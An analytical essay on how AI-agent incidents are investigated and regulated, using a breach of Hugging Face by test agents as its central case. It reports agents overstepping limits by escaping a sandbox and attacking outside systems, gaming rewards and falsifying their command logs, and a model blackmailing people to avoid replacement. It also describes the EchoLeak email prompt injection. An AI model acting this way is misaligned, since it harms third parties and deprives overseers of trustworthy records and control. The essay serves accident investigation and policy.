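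The 12 models tested broke the constraints in between 1.3 and 71.4 per cent of runs, with nine falling between 30 and 50 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models in the test, had the highest rate, so greater ability evidently doesn't guarantee better behaviour. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own actions, the models often recognised them as unethical, which means lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation for the violations.

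This study can't show how much the targets contributed, because both versions of each scenario include a target. *PropensityBench* is better for that because it has a condition without pressure. Li's study has only 80 scenario versions, so its lowest rate amounts to about one violation, and a second would have doubled it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models.

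Researchers also designed the scenarios to tempt a model, so an agent doing ordinary work should meet such conflicts far less often. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment on whether models would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. If that pattern is common, laboratory tests could understate how often models would behave harmfully if the same situations were real.

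Despite these weaknesses, the experiments provide the comparison that studies of human drift usually lack. Researchers tested the same model on the same task with and without pressure, and tested different models under the same pressure. Both the pressure and the choice of model made a large difference, so an investigator who attributes an incident only to the company's deadline or only to the model will miss part of the cause.

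### How far an agent is like a pressured worker

An AI agent with a difficult target and a rule in its way is in roughly the same position as the repairman who had two bolts left to grind. Both have a job to finish, a precaution that slows them down and a shortcut available. In both cases, managers can make a violation less likely by setting a realistic target, making the safe method easy and removing access to the dangerous tool. At PocketOS, removing the token from the file would have been equivalent to leaving an extinguisher beside every oven, except that it would have worked whether or not the agent was inclined to follow rules.

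The double bind is harder to find in AI agents. The coke factory's supervisors ridiculed operators who refused unsafe work, and people who refuse often enough may lose their jobs. An agent that stops and reports that it can't reach the target loses no wages and has no family to support, and nobody has shown that it feels the pressure. A message about a deadline still changes what the agent is likely to do next, because it changes the text the model is working from. Agents also don't get tired or bored, so the effort gradient in Rasmussen's diagram applies mainly to the people around them, who may stop reading requests for approval because there are so many.

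Those differences weaken the moral argument for leniency toward the operator. It was unfair to blame a shunter for breaking a rule that the job made impossible to follow, but it makes little sense to call a verdict unfair to Kiro unless AI systems have interests of their own. The unfairness falls on people such as the engineer, who may end up in what Elish called a moral crumple zone if a manager expects one person to check everything an agent does.

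Punishing an AI agent in the ordinary sense is pointless, but correcting it isn't. Dismissing a careless brakeman left the link-and-pin coupler in place for the next one. When a developer retrains a model, every copy changes, so a finding that the model was at fault can prevent accidents at companies other than PocketOS. An undetected bad disposition in a model is also more dangerous than a bad employee, because thousands of customers may be running the model at once. A second copy of the model is a poor check on the first one's work because it may have the same blind spot.

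Investigators can also run the substitution test on an AI agent, whereas for a person they must imagine what a comparable colleague would have done. Amazon could recreate the December environment, give Kiro the same task a thousand times and count how often it deletes the environment, then repeat the test with other models and a few engineers. If they all deleted it about equally often, Amazon would have good grounds for calling Kiro's involvement a coincidence.

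## How AI incidents are investigated

Rerunning the Kiro outage would require the same version of the model, the same permissions and a record of what the engineer typed. Amazon may have kept all of these, but outsiders have none of them. Outsiders lack the equivalent material for most AI incidents, so the public usually learns only what the company chooses to release about the cause.

### Three types of cause

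*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator should look for after an incident involving an AI agent, and which records would help. It draws on methods designed for human operators, including HFACS, and divides the possible causes into three types.

| Type of cause | What it covers | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | How developers trained the agent, instructed it and built the software around the model | Technical documentation, logs of changes, standing instructions, logs from filters and other components |
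| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent had on this occasion | The user's requests, web pages and files the agent read, tool versions, permissions and error messages |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

A coding agent adding payments to a website could make any of the four kinds of cognitive error. It might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or fail to understand that subscribers pay every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for faults in an agent's behaviour, and don't assume that agents think as people do.

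One framework for investigating AI incidents has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

The system factor is that Copilot's filters caught neither the instructions going in nor the private data coming out. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft had no suitable filter or one that failed, because the design is secret. Logs from each filter would settle this. The main contextual factor is that Copilot could read a stranger's email as well as the company's confidential files.

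The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the stranger's instructions for the user's, or that it recognised them as a stranger's and obeyed anyway. In the first case Microsoft would need to mark untrusted text more clearly, and in the second to train the model to refuse. The model's written reasoning might show which error it made, although such reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. An investigator with access to the system could check by sending the same email again with the sender clearly labelled.

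Nobody could plausibly have called EchoLeak user error, since the user did nothing. But the framework has two weaknesses in cases where people did make decisions. HFACS has separate levels for supervision and the organisation, whereas Ezell and colleagues have no category for management, so a manager who hears that an agent is misbehaving and lets it carry on doesn't fit any of their three types well. They also classify an agent's pursuit of a forbidden goal as a cognitive error, which blurs the distinction between a mistake and a violation.

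### What public databases leave out

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take most of their cases from the news. They can show roughly which industries and kinds of harm reporters write about, but they hold almost none of the records in the table above. When a chatbot insulted minority groups, the AI Incident Database listed the technical cause as "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data was unrepresentative. Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator with the records could have asked a more precise question, such as whether instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had skewed its training.

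Broad categories can also hide differences that matter for prevention. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database might list both as collisions with the same kind of injury and the same technical cause, although an engineer would have to fix different things.

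AI incident databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that some definitions include near misses while others require actual harm. They also found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI, though aviation and other hazardous industries treat them as a main source of warnings. There is no settled rule for when one incident ends and another begins, so an attack by 700 agents on the same company over a weekend could be counted as one incident or 700.

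The companies have the records, but they don't always keep them for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept most inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, extending that period if someone starts an investigation, and keeping logs longer where an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts.

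### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof.

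OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to see that something was wrong. A technical report by OpenAI, published on 26 August, describes them.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board to reach other agents, and agents were going online without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
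| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, made fixes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

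OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on these warnings. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". Both mention hindsight, which is a fair defence for the June alert. The on-call staff saw agents behaving like hackers during a hacking test, which is much less alarming if you don't know what happened two weeks later.

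The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over a real internal service. They fixed the weakness the agents had used before resuming. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though another team had seen an agent using it in May. The warning from Davis-Besse failed to reach Three Mile Island in a similar way, but at OpenAI the information only had to pass between teams in the same company.

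OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI led the main investigation, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company's own Safety and Security Committee would oversee it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and OpenAI describes it as one of the experts hired to assist its outside lawyers. Hugging Face investigated its own systems separately and published its findings on 29 July. Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

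The only outside investigation of the agents' behaviour came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms unusually openly. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the design of the test had contributed.

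Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company had investigated the problem and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR says the report notes any other removals that were important to the conclusions.

Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion, and finished with about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

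The investigators could not read most of this material themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens (about 1.5 million words) each. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. They noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have caught them.

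The logs were not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an investigator who relies on a log usually assumes that the operator couldn't edit it, and in these cases the operator was an agent trying to do that.

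In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". METR thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by sharing so much. But it admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that worry about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about the wording. Both views seem right, since OpenAI shared far more with outsiders than Amazon did after the Kiro outage but also decided what they could ask.

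### What the reports blamed

OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to four patterns:

- reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend
- persistence with tasks that seemed impossible
- communication with other agents through channels nobody had authorised
- adopting goals from other agents

OpenAI traced some of this behavior to training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The tendency to probe was therefore a latent condition that the developer had helped to create. OpenAI also named two failings closer to management: it had not applied its usual safeguards to internal tests, and staff had not passed on early warnings properly.

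The evidence for impossible tasks as a cause is fairly strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the difference may be that agents with hard tasks ran for longer. OpenAI considers the long runs a cause too, since it had allowed the agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy.

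METR and Redwood disagreed with the usual account that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so knowing this would not have helped them. Hugging Face's investigators, who could see what the agents had done but not their reasoning, concluded that they had come for the answers. One investigator told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

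METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept attacking when they already had the answers. It also shows the value of the reasoning logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep. The difference matters in practice because a company that thought its agents were attacking to get the answers might only hide the answers better.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and then went on with it. In the sense used for human operators, this was a violation rather than a misunderstanding. Some agents read the same message board and refused to take part. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, so neither the model nor the situation fully determined what an agent did.

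In later experiments by OpenAI, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they had the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' versions have. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but if they hold, running the test without those protections was a major cause. People made that decision for an understandable reason: OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable.

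Neither report blames an individual, and most of the findings concern the models and the technical barriers around them. OpenAI mentions on-call staff and leaders but doesn't explain who decided to resume testing on 7 July, what they had been told or whether they were under pressure to finish. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had reflected very little on its decision-making and safety culture. This criticism is reasonable, given that the NTSB looked much harder at Uber's management after the Tempe crash.

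The technical report describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Rasmussen distrusted such explanations of major accidents, and there is good reason to do so here. Agents had been leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet since May. In the same month, METR published a report on 44 earlier incidents in which agents from several companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests.

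### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require companies to report serious AI incidents. These laws set short reporting deadlines but differ on whether anyone must find out why the incident happened.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The provider must investigate |
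| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | The code asks for a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
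| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | Not required |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since August 2026. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies. Article 73 covers systems used for purposes such as hiring and medical care. The Act scheduled it for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

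In California, the developer must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies and a short, plain description. Under the European code, the developer must also reconstruct the chain of events and explain what contributed to the model's behaviour, including any safeguards that failed. The developer does this analysis itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but none of these rules requires an independent investigator after an incident.

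SB 53 might not cover the Hugging Face break-in. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to falsify their records, but OpenAI found little sign that this was aimed at human reviewers rather than the automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this provision applies. New York has adopted the same definition, so its law has the same gap.

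The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national centre for incident reports, probably run by the government's standards agency. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill now in Congress, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about certain incidents within seven days of discovering them, and the department to tell Congress about the most serious within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 25 June, about two weeks before the break-in. It covers attempts by a model to evade human oversight, so it would probably have applied to this case.

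The bill's chances are uncertain. Moran also helps lead a new group of House members on AI safety, which cited the Hugging Face break-in when it started in November. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, even though the White House firmly opposes regulating AI (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set up a confidential reporting channel but override the laws in California and New York.

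### Proposals for an accident board

A government can learn of an incident through mandatory reporting. In transport, a permanent board then finds out why it happened, and some people want an equivalent for AI. METR has asked companies to let independent researchers lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review those investigations thoroughly. It wants the researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. An American transport board can already demand equivalent access after a crash.

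| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
| Access to evidence | The board can issue subpoenas | The investigators could only ask |
| Final text | The board votes on its own findings | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Decisions by management | Included | Excluded |
| Power to order changes | None | None |

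The last row describes a real limit on what a board could achieve. In July 2026 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still urging Congress to end a months-long dispute and pass aviation safety reforms (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). A bill proposed by two House members that month, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order emergency action against a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Giving investigators that power as well would be unwise, because engineers might be as wary of talking to people who could switch off their product as pilots once were of reporting their errors to the FAA.

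The nearest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began studying major computer break-ins in 2022. Its members came from government and industry. Although it had no power to demand evidence, it concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law, with outside experts serving two-year terms in a personal capacity. Congress didn't pass the bill, which made the board easy to close. President Trump abolished the board in January 2025, and ExecutiveGov reports that senators later asked for its return. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reports that members of both parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents in November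 2026.

Companies reasonably worry about secrecy. The logs from the Hugging Face incident, for example, contain commercial secrets and working methods for breaking into computers, and OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. But investigators can examine material without publishing it. American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, yet the board uses them to explain crashes. Too much secrecy would prevent other developers from learning what they need to know from an incident. Moran's bill would shield companies' reports from public disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. A useful warning might therefore not reach other developers unless Commerce Department officials found a way to share it.

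Liability is a stronger objection. A frank account of missed warnings would help anyone suing the company, and OpenAI already faces questions from several states. Hiring experts through lawyers can help a company keep the experts' work out of court. Congress dealt with part of this problem in aviation by barring the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages, while letting victims use the underlying facts. It could do the same for an AI board. Some companies would still withhold information, so the board would need subpoena power.

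The NTSB often spends a year or more on a major investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model twice. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. Transport investigators already do this through preliminary reports and urgent recommendations. A late report could still be useful, because developers reuse training methods from one model to the next. A board would also have to be selective, because it could not give 44 incidents a year the attention that the NTSB gives a fatal crash.

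Investigators also need the evidence to be preserved. Within about two weeks of the break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model and moved its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to restricted storage. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant METR could not rerun the same situation with a solvable task, or without the message board, to see whether the model would still have attacked. OpenAI still has the weights, so an investigative board with the power to demand secure access could run those tests.
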